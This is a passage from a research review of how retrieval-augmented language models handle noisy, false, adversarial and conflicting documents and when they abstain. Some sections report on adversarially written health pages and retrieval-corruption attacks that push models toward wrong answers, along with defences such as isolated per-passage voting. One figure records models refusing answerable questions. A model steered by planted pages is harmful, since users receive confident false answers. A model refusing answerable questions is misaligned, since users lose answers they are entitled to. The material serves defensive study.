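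*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the same effect with the original set-up, then showed how much it depended on that set-up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, the program stopped the model after 15, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained one of the reference strings. A model that opens with a preamble can be cut off before it reaches the answer. If random text made its replies more direct, its score would rise even if it read the documents no better.

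Mazuryk and colleagues raised the limit on answer length to 100 tokens, rewrote the instructions and used the chat format that the models expected. They also tested newer models, all with seven or eight billion parameters. With the looser settings, accuracy without random text improved, and the benefit of adding random text disappeared for several of the newer models and shrank substantially for Llama 3. Truncated and malformed answers accounted for a large share of the errors. Others can reproduce the effect, but it is a poor reason to pad a search system's context with random pages.

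The difference between random text and near misses holds despite this dispute. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that tests the two separately using whole documents, similarly summarises earlier work as showing that the harm a bad document does depends on how it relates to the question. Noise experiments that use only random text therefore probably make a system look more robust than it is, since a working retriever rarely returns random text.

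Newer models also handle merely irrelevant documents better. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, reran the RGB benchmark with five documents per question. On questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-3.5 fell from 55% correct without noise to 34% when 40% of the documents were noise, while the newer GPT-4o-mini fell only from 82% to 80%. On simpler questions, GPT-4o-mini lost no accuracy even when 80% of the documents were noise. Amamou and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's memory. If they are right, the test partly measures what the model already knew.

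### False pages, and pages written to mislead

Memory gives much less protection against false documents. In the same rerun, GPT-3.5 answered 93% of questions correctly with no documents and 9% with documents that contained a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini fell from 96% to 71%. Accuracy dropped even though the standard RGB prompt includes a warning that the documents may contain errors.

Amamou and colleagues also converted the documents into a network of linked facts and told the model to answer from those alone. GPT-4o-mini then scored 0%. When the documents are false, a model that follows strict grounding instructions more closely is more likely to answer wrongly.

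RGB's false documents are artificial, so they don't show how models react to the bad pages that people publish. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of health questions from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each question asks whether a treatment works. Human assessors had labelled real web pages as helpful if they were credible and agreed with the medical consensus, or harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers added six kinds of adversarial text that a language model wrote to look credible while promoting the wrong answer.

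In the main experiment, the model received one question and one document. The table shows the share of answers that took the correct side when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
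| Worst adversarial kind | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4.1 could answer most of the general health questions from memory, but one harmful page made most of its answers wrong. GPT-5 was hardly more robust on these questions, though it did better on COVID-19. With the mildest adversarial texts, GPT-4.1 still had 62.9% accuracy on general health. These texts did less damage than ordinary harmful pages, so whether a document is adversarial is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

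The gap between the two collections is large considering how similar the scores are without documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation. But the COVID-19 pages came from news sites and the general health pages from the wider web, so the harmful COVID-19 pages may have been less forceful. The results for the most harmful kind of adversarial document favour the researchers' explanation, because these texts were not derived from those pages and still did less harm on COVID-19.

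The measurements have two weaknesses. First, the collections contain only 27 and 22 usable questions, and the 95% interval around the 88.9% figure runs from 74% to 100%. Second, a language model decided which side each answer took. A second model agreed with it closely, but two models can make the same mistakes, and the researchers list the lack of human checks as a limitation.

Search systems usually read several pages, so the balance between good and bad ones matters too. For general health questions that presupposed the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% with one text of the worst adversarial kind. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second. In pools of ten passages, eight helpful ones and two bad ones gave nearly perfect scores. Two helpful ones and eight of the worst kind gave 4.35%. It looks as if the answer follows whichever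 side supplies most of the text, but the majority always came first in these pools, so position may have contributed. (The figure of 4.35% is one in 23, which suggests that only 23 questions lie behind it.)

Ranking increased the share of adversarial text. When the researchers used a standard reranking model to choose the ten best passages on each general health question, about 94% of those passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. Most of that 94% reflects how the researchers built the collection, in which adversarial texts already made up 77% of the documents. Few real topics have such a high proportion of adversarial text. The reranker still favoured adversarial text by a factor of roughly three, since the collection had six adversarial texts for every helpful page and the top ten had about 19.

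### Questions that carry a false premise

A question can also presuppose something untrue, and this can mislead both the retriever and the writer. Amirshahi and colleagues isolated the effect on the writer by keeping the document fixed and changing only the wording. For example, "Can dupixent treat eczema?" became "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" (It can.)

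Without documents, wording that presupposed the wrong answer cut GPT-4.1's score on general health from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a helpful page, the score fell only from 98.2% to 93.0%, so good evidence offset most of the harm from the wording. A harmful page alone lowered the score from 88.9% to 37.7%, and the wording lowered it further to 32.6%.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a question's wording affect retrieval as well. They describe a user who believes shark cartilage cures cancer and asks, "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" The pages that best match this question are likely to include some that promote the supposed cure. To measure such effects, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,610 questions from Natural Questions without changing the right answer. They illustrate the method with questions such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"

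| Retrieval method | Model writing the answer | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, a standard retriever | Qwen-3-8B | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| The same with an ordinary reranker | Qwen-3-8B | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| The same with an ordinary reranker | GPT-4o | 53.8% | 46.9% |

A larger model gave better answers but lost about as much accuracy from the rewriting as the smaller one. The losses, five to seven percentage points, are small compared with those from harmful health pages. They are also only partly a measure of false premises, because about a third of the rewritten questions contain an unrelated remark, such as one about the eyes of the mantis shrimp, instead of a false belief.

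The retriever and the writer both received the rewritten question, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy which of them failed. Liu and colleagues blame the retriever for fetching pages that echo the premise, but they give examples of such pages rather than a count. They report that, for rewritten questions with a passage containing the answer in the top 100, the ordinary reranker ranked such a passage first 36.5% of the time. Without the same figure for the original wording, it is hard to tell how much the premise affected the ranking.

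### When two reputable pages disagree

Every experiment described so far has an answer key that identifies the wrong document. Search systems also face conflicts that no answer key could settle. For example, two national health agencies may recommend different starting ages for the same screening test, and a search may return both pages. Each page is relevant, current, honest and accurate about its own agency's advice. Only the "in conflict" row of the first table applies, and it describes the pair rather than either page alone. A model that reads only one of the pages will write a fully supported answer with an accurate citation, but leave the user believing that doctors agree.

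Discarding one of the pages would make the retrieved set more consistent but the answer worse. One comparison system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) takes this approach, writing its answer from only the top-ranked passage to avoid disagreements between passages. A citation audit would not reveal any problem with the resulting answer.

A more useful test is whether removing a page would improve the answer. By this test, the stale premiere announcement is noise, but neither agency's page is, because the user needs to know that the two conflict.

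Sometimes two pages that seem to disagree are both right about slightly different things. In the Washington University audit, cited pages gave two different years for the film *Good Grief*. Both could be correct if the film reached a few cinemas in one year and a wider audience in the next. Pages can also seem to contradict each other because they are about different people or places with the same name.

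*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a classification that covers much of this variety: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Each calls for a different kind of answer. For example, a system should combine complementary pages but present conflicting opinions as a disagreement. According to earlier work the paper cites, models often fail to adapt their answers this way unless the prompt includes instructions for handling conflicts.

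### From injected noise to real search results

Researchers inject noise so that they know which document is bad, can choose how much noise to add, and can compare the same question with and without it. Real search results don't give them this control, and most recent datasets of conflicting evidence are at least partly artificial.

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects true evidence from Wikipedia and a database of linked facts, then generates false evidence that contradicts it. *MAGIC* (2025) uses OpenAI's o3-mini to write contradictions between passages, some of which appear only when a reader combines several statements. For example, if one page says the museum opened in 1986 and another says it opened six years after Marley's death, the reader has to know that he died in 1981 to notice the conflict. *MAGIC* acknowledges that using a language model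 to write conflicts may seem paradoxical, since such models are not good at recognising them, and has people check the results.

These checks matter because injected conflicts do not always turn out as intended. *ConflictRAG* used GPT-4o to build a set of 500 examples, 150 with factual conflicts, 125 with conflicts over time, 100 with conflicts of opinion and 125 with no conflict. Human reviewers checked 100 of them and found that 91% were as intended. A model marked wrong on the other 9% might have been right. The paper also warns that such a set may have an unrealistic mix of cases and that inserting conflicts may leave traces. A model could learn to spot these traces without getting better at spotting false pages written by people. The paper draws its main conclusions from other datasets.

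Even a perfect injection experiment measures only half of what a search company needs to know. Suppose that each affected query suffers from one kind of noise. If noise of kind $k$ affects a share $p_k$ of queries and lowers accuracy by $d_k$ when it does, the total loss is

$$L = \sum_k p_k \, d_k$$

Injection experiments estimate $d_k$. For GPT-4.1 and a single harmful page on general health, $d_k$ is 88.9 − 37.7, or about 51 percentage points. Overall accuracy would fall by about half a point if one health query in a hundred returned only such a page, and by about ten points if one in five did. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real searches, because the researchers chose how often the model saw a harmful page.

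The damage $d_k$ also varies by model. RGB's false documents lowered GPT-3.5's score by 84 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 25. The newest model used to generate answers in these experiments was GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, so the figures may overstate the harm to a current system. They could also understate it if people who write misleading pages have improved their methods.

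Estimating $p_k$ requires labels on real search results. *ConflictRAG* detected conflicts for about 68% of the questions in AmbigQA, but that dataset was built to study ambiguity, so its questions should produce more conflicts than ordinary ones. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) comes closer with CONFLICTS, a dataset that pairs varied queries with real search results. According to the paper, it is the first dataset of its type with human labels for the kind of conflict. But the queries were chosen for variety, so the share of each kind in CONFLICTS may not match its share in everyday searches.

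## Keeping an answer on good evidence without retraining the writer

A company that runs a search service may rent the language model that writes its answers, or use the same model in other products, so it often can't retrain the model for search. The company can still change what the model reads, how the retrieved text enters the model's computation, how the model picks each token, and what happens to a draft before the user sees it. Some of these methods require training a smaller helper model, but the model that writes the answers can stay unchanged.

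### Choosing what the writer reads

Relevance ranking lets distractors through because they resemble the question. Developers therefore also try to select text by whether it helps a model reach the right answer. A selector has to learn this from examples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that earlier systems labelled these examples with crude rules, such as whether a passage contains the text of the reference answer. This rule would count a page about Berlin's nightlife as useful evidence for a question about the capital of Germany, even if the page never says that Berlin is the capital.

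EviOmni first writes out its reasoning about what the passages contribute, then writes a short extract for the writer to use in place of the passages. Its GRPO training used a reward that combined the answer's match with the reference and the text's length and format. A model that can still see the full passages may answer well even if its extract left out the crucial line. Training therefore also had the model answer with the passages and the reasoning hidden, so that a bad extract would lead to a bad answer and a low reward.

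The main risk of extraction is losing the answer. In a preliminary experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 620 examples, with or without the reasoning step, and tested it on questions whose passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the extract kept the answer 70.8% of the time without reasoning and 75.2% with it, so even with reasoning the answer was lost about a quarter of the time. The table shows exact match for the 1.5-billion-parameter version after full training. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one page.

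| What the model answers from | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Text shortened by a factor of (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 13.7% | 12.4% | – |
| Five full passages | 42.0% | 19.2% | 1 |
| Extract by FilCo, an earlier filter | 36.6% | 18.2% | 16.3 |
| Extract by EviOmni | 41.1% | 20.5% | 38.1 |

Extraction gives nearly the same accuracy with a thirty-eighth of the text, which saves money for anyone who pays by the token. The evidence that it improves answers is weaker, since the only gain over the full passages was a small one on HotpotQA. Extraction did help against irrelevant text, as EviOmni with eight irrelevant passages added did better than FilCo with none.

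EviOmni is less suited to false and outdated pages, because its training rewards it for finding the answer in Wikipedia passages that are mostly true. If a page announces that "Skibidi" will premiere on 27 August 2025, a good extractor would keep that sentence. But it might well drop the date at the top of the page, which is the writer's best clue that the page is old.

A system can also select pages by who published them. Lee, Back and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Authority*, used a model that reads both text and images to score how authoritative a web page is. They then trained a retriever in three stages to consider both this score and relevance. Their three-billion-parameter retriever matched a 14-billion-parameter baseline, and they report that it improved user engagement and reliability in live tests on a commercial search engine.

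This should help most with questions about health or money, where a relevant page can still be dangerous. But it doesn't stop the writer from misreporting a good page. And if the score depends partly on a page's appearance, people who write misleading pages can copy the look that scores well.

### Weighting retrieved words inside the model

Selection usually keeps or discards whole passages or sentences. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, work at the level of single tokens and don't put the retrieved text in the prompt at all. A separate encoder, a small language model that turns text into vectors, reads three chunks of up to 256 tokens each and produces a vector $c_j$ for every token. A filter then compares each of these with $h$, the writer's internal state at the last position of its input, and adds a weighted mixture of them to that state:

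$$\gamma_j = \sigma(w^\top [c_j; h] + b), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + s \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_j \mu_j \gamma_j c_j\Big)$$

Here $[c_j; h]$ is the two vectors joined end to end, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the question is when the Bob Marley Museum opened, $\gamma_j$ should be close to 1 for "1986" and close to 0 for "reggae". The factor $\mu_j$ is a learned weight for the token's position, since highly ranked chunks tend to be more useful. LayerNorm rescales the sum, and $s$ sets the overall strength.

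Training updates the encoder and the filter but keeps the writer's parameters frozen. A penalty on the average $\gamma_j$ trains the filter to let few tokens through. Chen and colleagues call this a "gated" filter. Its gate controls how much text mixes into the model's computation, unlike reward gates, which use one score to set how much the others count.

The ReFilter paper tests robustness by replacing 33% and then 66% of the retrieved content with unrelated text from medical Wikipedia articles. It reports that ReFilter lost less accuracy than the comparison methods with every writer tested. A separate experiment on clean retrieval suggests that the token weights contribute most to ReFilter's performance. With a small Qwen model as the writer, ReFilter averaged 25.2 on F1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the reference answer. Weighting whole chunks instead of tokens reduced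 this to 24.1, and removing the token weights reduced it to 22.2.

The main comparison with ordinary retrieval overstates ReFilter's advantage, because ReFilter had trained on questions from each of the four question sets used in the test. With Llama-3-8B as the writer, ReFilter averaged 36.9 over those sets and ordinary retrieval averaged 30.3. When Chen and colleagues trained the filter on general data instead, ReFilter scored higher than ordinary retrieval with two of the four writers (33.3 to 30.3, and 21.4 to 18.7) and slightly lower with the other two.

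Medical text is also about the easiest noise to filter out of an answer about films. The filter learns which words fit the question and lead to the expected answer, but its training doesn't teach it to recognise a false page on the right topic. Another drawback for a search product is that the writer never receives the passages as text, so it can't quote them or cite a numbered page.

### Contrasting answers with and without the documents

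LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, read a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, it still answered "Two", which had been true for most of its training data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding for such cases. At every token, the model runs once with the documents and once without, and the method exaggerates the difference:

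$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z_t^{\text{doc}} - \alpha\, z_t^{\text{mem}}\big]$$

The $z$ are logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary retrieval. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory.

It is easiest to see what this does by comparing two candidate tokens. If one leads the other by $g_{\text{doc}}$ with the documents and by $g_{\text{mem}}$ without them, its new lead is

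$$g_{\text{doc}} + \alpha\,(g_{\text{doc}} - g_{\text{mem}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Three" trails "Two" by 2.5 from memory and by only 0.5 with the document. The document narrows the gap by 2.0, but "Two" still leads. With $\alpha = 1$, that 2.0 is added again, which gives "Three" a lead of $-0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5$. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Three" rises from 38% to 82%.

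The method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a question set in which a random name or other entity replaces the right answer in each document. A model scores by repeating this false answer, so the score measures how closely the model follows the document. The gain on the original documents, from 23.8% to 34.0%, is more encouraging for a search company.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, argue that a single $\alpha$ is too blunt. Memory and document usually clash over a few tokens, such as a name or a year, and pushing just as hard on "the" and "of" can damage the rest of the sentence. FIDES sets a separate strength for each token:

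$$\alpha_t = \max\big(0.1,\; 1.5\,(0.5\,O_t + 0.3\,S_t + 0.2\,N_t)\big)$$

$O_t$ measures how much the documents change the next-token probabilities. $S_t$ measures how much they change the model's internal states at each layer. $N_t$ measures how much the middle layer's prediction differs from the last layer's, as a sign that the prediction is unsettled. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B.

| | Ordinary retrieval | Context-aware decoding | FIDES |
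|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a passage edited to be false (NQ-Swap) | 70.2% | 81.6% | 88.2% |
| Exact match with unedited passages (Natural Questions) | 74.5% | 66.8% | 80.6% |
| Points lost on PopQA with 50% irrelevant documents | 12.8 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| Time per token | 31 ms | 60 ms | 65 ms |

PopQA is another set of factual questions, and the added documents were random. Random documents do special harm to a method that compares two predictions, though in theory they shouldn't. Shi and colleagues note that text with no bearing on the answer leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method has no difference to exaggerate.

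But real models do react to irrelevant text. Suppose the model's memory gives the right answer a lead of 1.0 over a wrong one, and a few pages full of other names cut that lead to 0.3. With ordinary retrieval, the model still answers correctly. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the strength that Yu and colleagues used for context-aware decoding, the lead becomes $0.3 + 1.5 \times (0.3 - 1.0) = -0.75$, and the wrong answer wins. The method amplifies a document's effect whether the document informed the model or distracted it, and it subtracts the memory that favored the right answer.

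That explains how context-aware decoding can do worse than ordinary retrieval, but a difference of 1.3 points is weak evidence that it generally does. An $\alpha$ of 1.5 is also higher than the values Shi and colleagues used. At that value the method lost 7.7 points even on sound passages, so part of its poor performance may come from setting $\alpha$ too high.

The much smaller loss for FIDES is harder to explain. Yu and colleagues say that irrelevant text produces weak signals, so FIDES reduces the contrast and falls back on the model's memory. But as $\alpha_t$ approaches zero, their formula reduces to $z^{\text{doc}}$, the prediction with all the irrelevant documents still in the context, which is ordinary retrieval. Weak signals should therefore make FIDES lose about 12.8 points too, so something else must account for the seven-point difference.

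Yu and colleagues also report an average $\alpha_t$ of 0.842 on answer tokens, which doesn't fit their other figures. With the averages they give for $O_t$ and $S_t$, and $N_t$ at its maximum of 1, the formula yields at most 0.77. It would be good for another group to reproduce the result before anyone builds on it.

### Trusting the documents more, or less

In one FIDES test, an edited passage states that helium has atomic number 1, and a model passes by answering "helium". Yu and colleagues chose such tests to measure whether a model follows its evidence separately from whether that evidence is correct, and they acknowledge that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence. A search company needs to know what happens when it can't tell whether the evidence is correct.

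Consider only the questions on which the documents and the model's memory give different answers. Let the documents be right in a share $d$ of these cases and memory in a share $m$, and let $f$ be how often the model follows the documents. If it follows them equally often whether or not they are right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,d + (1-f)\,m$$

Raising $f$ by some amount changes accuracy by that amount times $(d - m)$. On NQ-Swap, FIDES raised $f$ from about 70% to 88%. If the documents are right in 80% of conflicts ($d = 0.80$) and memory in 15% ($m = 0.15$), as might happen with recent news, the same increase raises accuracy by $0.18 \times 0.65$, or about 12 percentage points. If the documents are right in 30% and memory in 60%, as might happen with a popular health myth, accuracy falls by about 5 points.

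Prompting involves the same dilemma. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tests models with two instructions. The strict one tells the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer from them even if they appear mistaken. The soft one tells it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts. Under the strict instruction, the model answers the World Cup question correctly but wrongly names helium as the first element. The soft instruction should lead it to answer hydrogen, but a model with old training data may regard Argentina's outdated total of two World Cups as a well-known fact.

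Filtering and token weighting don't solve this problem. Once a false page has got through, a writer that relies more on its documents also relies more on that page. It would help to follow the documents more often when they are right than when they are wrong, but a system needs some information about which ones to believe to do that. A fair test also has to include both correct and incorrect documents. The benchmark in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has documents that entail the right answer and others that make a plausible false claim without identifying it as false.

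### Answering from each document separately

One source of such information is agreement between documents. An ordinary prompt contains all the retrieved pages, so a single malicious page can affect how the model interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately, and say "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. A bad passage can then corrupt only the answer it was used for. The system combines these separate answers into a final one.

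In the simplest version, the answer from each passage counts as one vote. If the top answer among the sound passages leads the runner-up by more votes than there are bad passages, the bad passages cannot change the result.

| False documents | Votes from the sound documents | Lead | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four for 1986 | 4 | Yes, since 4 is more than 1 |
| 1 | Two for 1986, one misread as 1987, one "I don't know" | 1 | No, since the false page could force a tie |
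| 3 | Two for 1986 | 2 | No, since 2 is less than 3 |

With three false documents, the system may still pick the right year by chance. If they say 1985, 1987 and 1988, the right year wins with two votes. If all three say 1987, the wrong year wins by three to two, and the vote would be the same if 1987 were right and the other two documents were wrong.

The guarantee therefore assumes that useful, sound passages outnumber malicious ones, which the method cannot check. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly test with one malicious passage in ten. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to capture all the top results of a trusted search engine. That seems reasonable for attacks, but websites also copy honest errors from each other, and five pages repeating one mistaken blog post count as five votes.

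Voting works for multiple-choice questions but is harder with free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of the method extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. It then prompts the model to answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Another version adds up, across passages, the next-token probabilities that the model predicts from each one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one bad passage has limited influence on the sum.

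On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Xiang and colleagues could prove that 38% of the answers would be right whatever an attacker wrote within the assumed limit. The other correct answers have no such guarantee, but the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The proof for each question uses the clean passages and the reference answer, so a live system couldn't produce one for a new query.

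It matters that each answer comes from different documents. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) also takes a majority vote, but all of its voters read the same pool of documents. Its rationale is that the majority is likely to be right even if noise misleads one or two voters. This holds if the voters' errors are independent, as when the model occasionally misreads a good page, but a persuasive false page in the shared pool can mislead all of them at once.

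Isolating pages also has drawbacks. If one page says the museum opened five years after Marley's death and another says he died in 1981, neither gives the opening year alone, so both votes are "I don't know". Larger groups let the model combine pages, but then one bad page spoils its whole group. Voting also works poorly for the two health agencies that recommend different screening ages, since the advice repeated on more pages would win and the answer would omit the disagreement. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) handles this better in principle. The system estimates how strongly each chunk of text supports each candidate claim and, where the chunks disagree, records the conflict as uncertainty instead of averaging it away.

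Votes can be weighted. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) considers each document's search rank or another sign of reliability when it selects and samples documents. This could help in the case with three false documents. Suppose the two sound documents are official pages with a weight of 0.9 each, and the three false ones are blogs with a weight of 0.3 each. Then 1986 wins by 1.8 to 0.9, although fewer pages support it. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and date because attackers can manipulate both. If they can, weighting gives the attacker's documents more influence. The choice depends on how hard a search engine's ranking is to manipulate, which can't be determined by a proof about the voting rule.

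### Checking and revising the draft

The last chance to correct an answer is after the model has written it. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025), which reviews ways to reduce such errors, describes a research-then-revise procedure in which the model writes a draft, retrieves evidence for it and corrects whatever conflicts with that evidence. In a search system, a reviser would split the draft into atomic claims and check each one against the retrieved pages.

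This method repairs much of the invented museum answer from earlier. The reviser keeps the claim that the museum is in Kingston because page 1 supports it. The claim about Marley's former home cites the wrong page, so the reviser changes the citation to page 2. No retrieved page mentions that Marley died in 1981, so the reviser finds a source or deletes the sentence. The opening year of 1987 passes because page 1 gives that year.

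The reviser also depends on its checker. If the checker misses one fact in six, as the model in the audit of Google's overviews did, and the missed facts are unsupported as often as the others, the reviser can remove at most five sixths of the unsupported claims. That would reduce Google's rate of unsupported claims from 11% to a little under 2%, assuming that the checker recognises every unsupported claim it sees and the rewriting adds no new ones.

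The wording of the reviser's search query also affects which evidence it finds. If the query is the sentence "The museum opened in 1987", the search will tend to return pages that say 1987, much as a question with a false premise tends to return pages that share the premise. The reviser then cites a page for a sentence that the model wrote before seeing that page, which is post-rationalisation by design. A neutral query, "When did the Bob Marley Museum open?", is more likely to find a page that says 1986. The reviser then has two pages that disagree, and must either decide which to believe or tell the reader that the sources conflict.

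## Sufficient evidence and when to abstain

Sometimes none of the retrieved pages contains an answer, correct or incorrect. A search for the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum might return ten pages of ticket prices and visitor reviews. The system can then search again, let the model answer from memory, or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient. To choose well, it first has to recognise that the answer is missing.

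### What makes evidence sufficient

The usual starting point is the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), under which retrieved text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the text. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. A system can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, which is essential for live search.

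Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give the example question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film, and another says that he was born in 1969. Neither answers the question alone, but together they do. A system therefore has to judge the passages as a set. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *SURE-RAG* that a system will answer too often if it scores passages one at a time and relies on the highest score, because one passage can look supportive while another necessary fact is missing.

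The table varies the second passage. The last row is invented.

| Passages | Relevant? | Sufficient? | If the model answers "1969" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bong directed it; Bong was born in 1969 | Yes | Yes | Correct and supported |
| Bong directed it; the film won an award in 2019 | Yes | No | Correct but unsupported |
| Bong directed it; Bong was born in 1970 | Yes | Yes | Correct, but the evidence contradicts it |

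In the middle row, a model that learned Bong's birth year in training may answer confidently and correctly, but the evidence is still insufficient because sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages. In the last row, the evidence is sufficient but false. The old "Skibidi" announcement is also sufficient, but out of date. A sufficiency check can therefore catch missing evidence, but not evidence that is false or outdated.

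The reader may combine facts from the text but not add connections the text lacks. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The text would establish his birthplace if it also said that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

If a text contains several plausible answers, Joren and colleagues call it sufficient only if it also shows which version of the question each one answers. Two health agencies' pages that recommend different screening ages are sufficient, because a system can attribute each recommendation to its agency. Two blog posts that give 1986 and 1987 for the same museum opening are not, because nothing in them shows that they answer different versions of the question.

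### Models often answer anyway

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question came with enough context to answer it. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They also sampled questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four facts, and the model labeled 55.4% of them as having insufficient context.

The models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). The researchers suspect that having any context makes a model more confident. These are 2024 models, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

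The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to memory, but many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and partial evidence can supply the one fact the model lacked. Some cases were probably labelling errors.

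A system that abstained whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose these correct answers. How much that matters depends on whether users only want the answer or also need to check it. As a compromise, Joren and colleagues use a small statistical model that combines the sufficiency label with the writer's confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a chosen level. Among the answers the system gave, this increased the correct share by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the combination did no better than confidence alone because the model was so rarely right.

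The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to instruct it to, but two recent studies found sharply different results on how well this works. In one, Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

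Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models a short reference text and a three-part question, but the text often covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student asks whether their degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether their grade average is high enough, but the text doesn't cover grades. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 90%. A short instruction to answer only from the text and to say which parts it didn't cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively.

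The kind of gap in the evidence probably explains the difference. Model size doesn't, because Llama-3.1-8B is no larger than several of the models that failed the other test. Mohammadi wrote the reference texts so that each part of the question rested on separate knowledge. Chen and colleagues used near misses, such as a set with one necessary passage swapped for a related one, which are closer to what a retriever returns when it fails. Mohammadi's study is also a one-person pilot with 30 cases.

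It does show that abstention can be partial. Under a binary label, the student's text would count as insufficient, but the best response answers two parts and declines the third. Most of the errors that remained despite the instruction were exaggerations of the text, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". With Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers to parts the text covered and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim of this sort. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%.

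Chen and colleagues built a separate checker, RINSE, that estimates whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes an answer. It reads only the question and the passages, and adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model, GPT-6 Luna, and 50% for chance.

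This result is impressive for a checker that takes 36.5 milliseconds, but ranking pairs is easier than deciding when to abstain. Putting RINSE in front of the 12 models reduced the average rate of answering on insufficient evidence from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the rate on sufficient evidence from 86.1% to 78.3%. If both kinds of question are equally common, the system lost about five answers on sufficient evidence for every eight it avoided on insufficient evidence.

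### GRACE: training the writer to judge its evidence

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the answer-writing model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The training data need both sufficient and insufficient sets of passages. If the sufficient sets contain only supporting passages and the insufficient sets contain only random ones, the model can learn to recognise random text instead of missing evidence.

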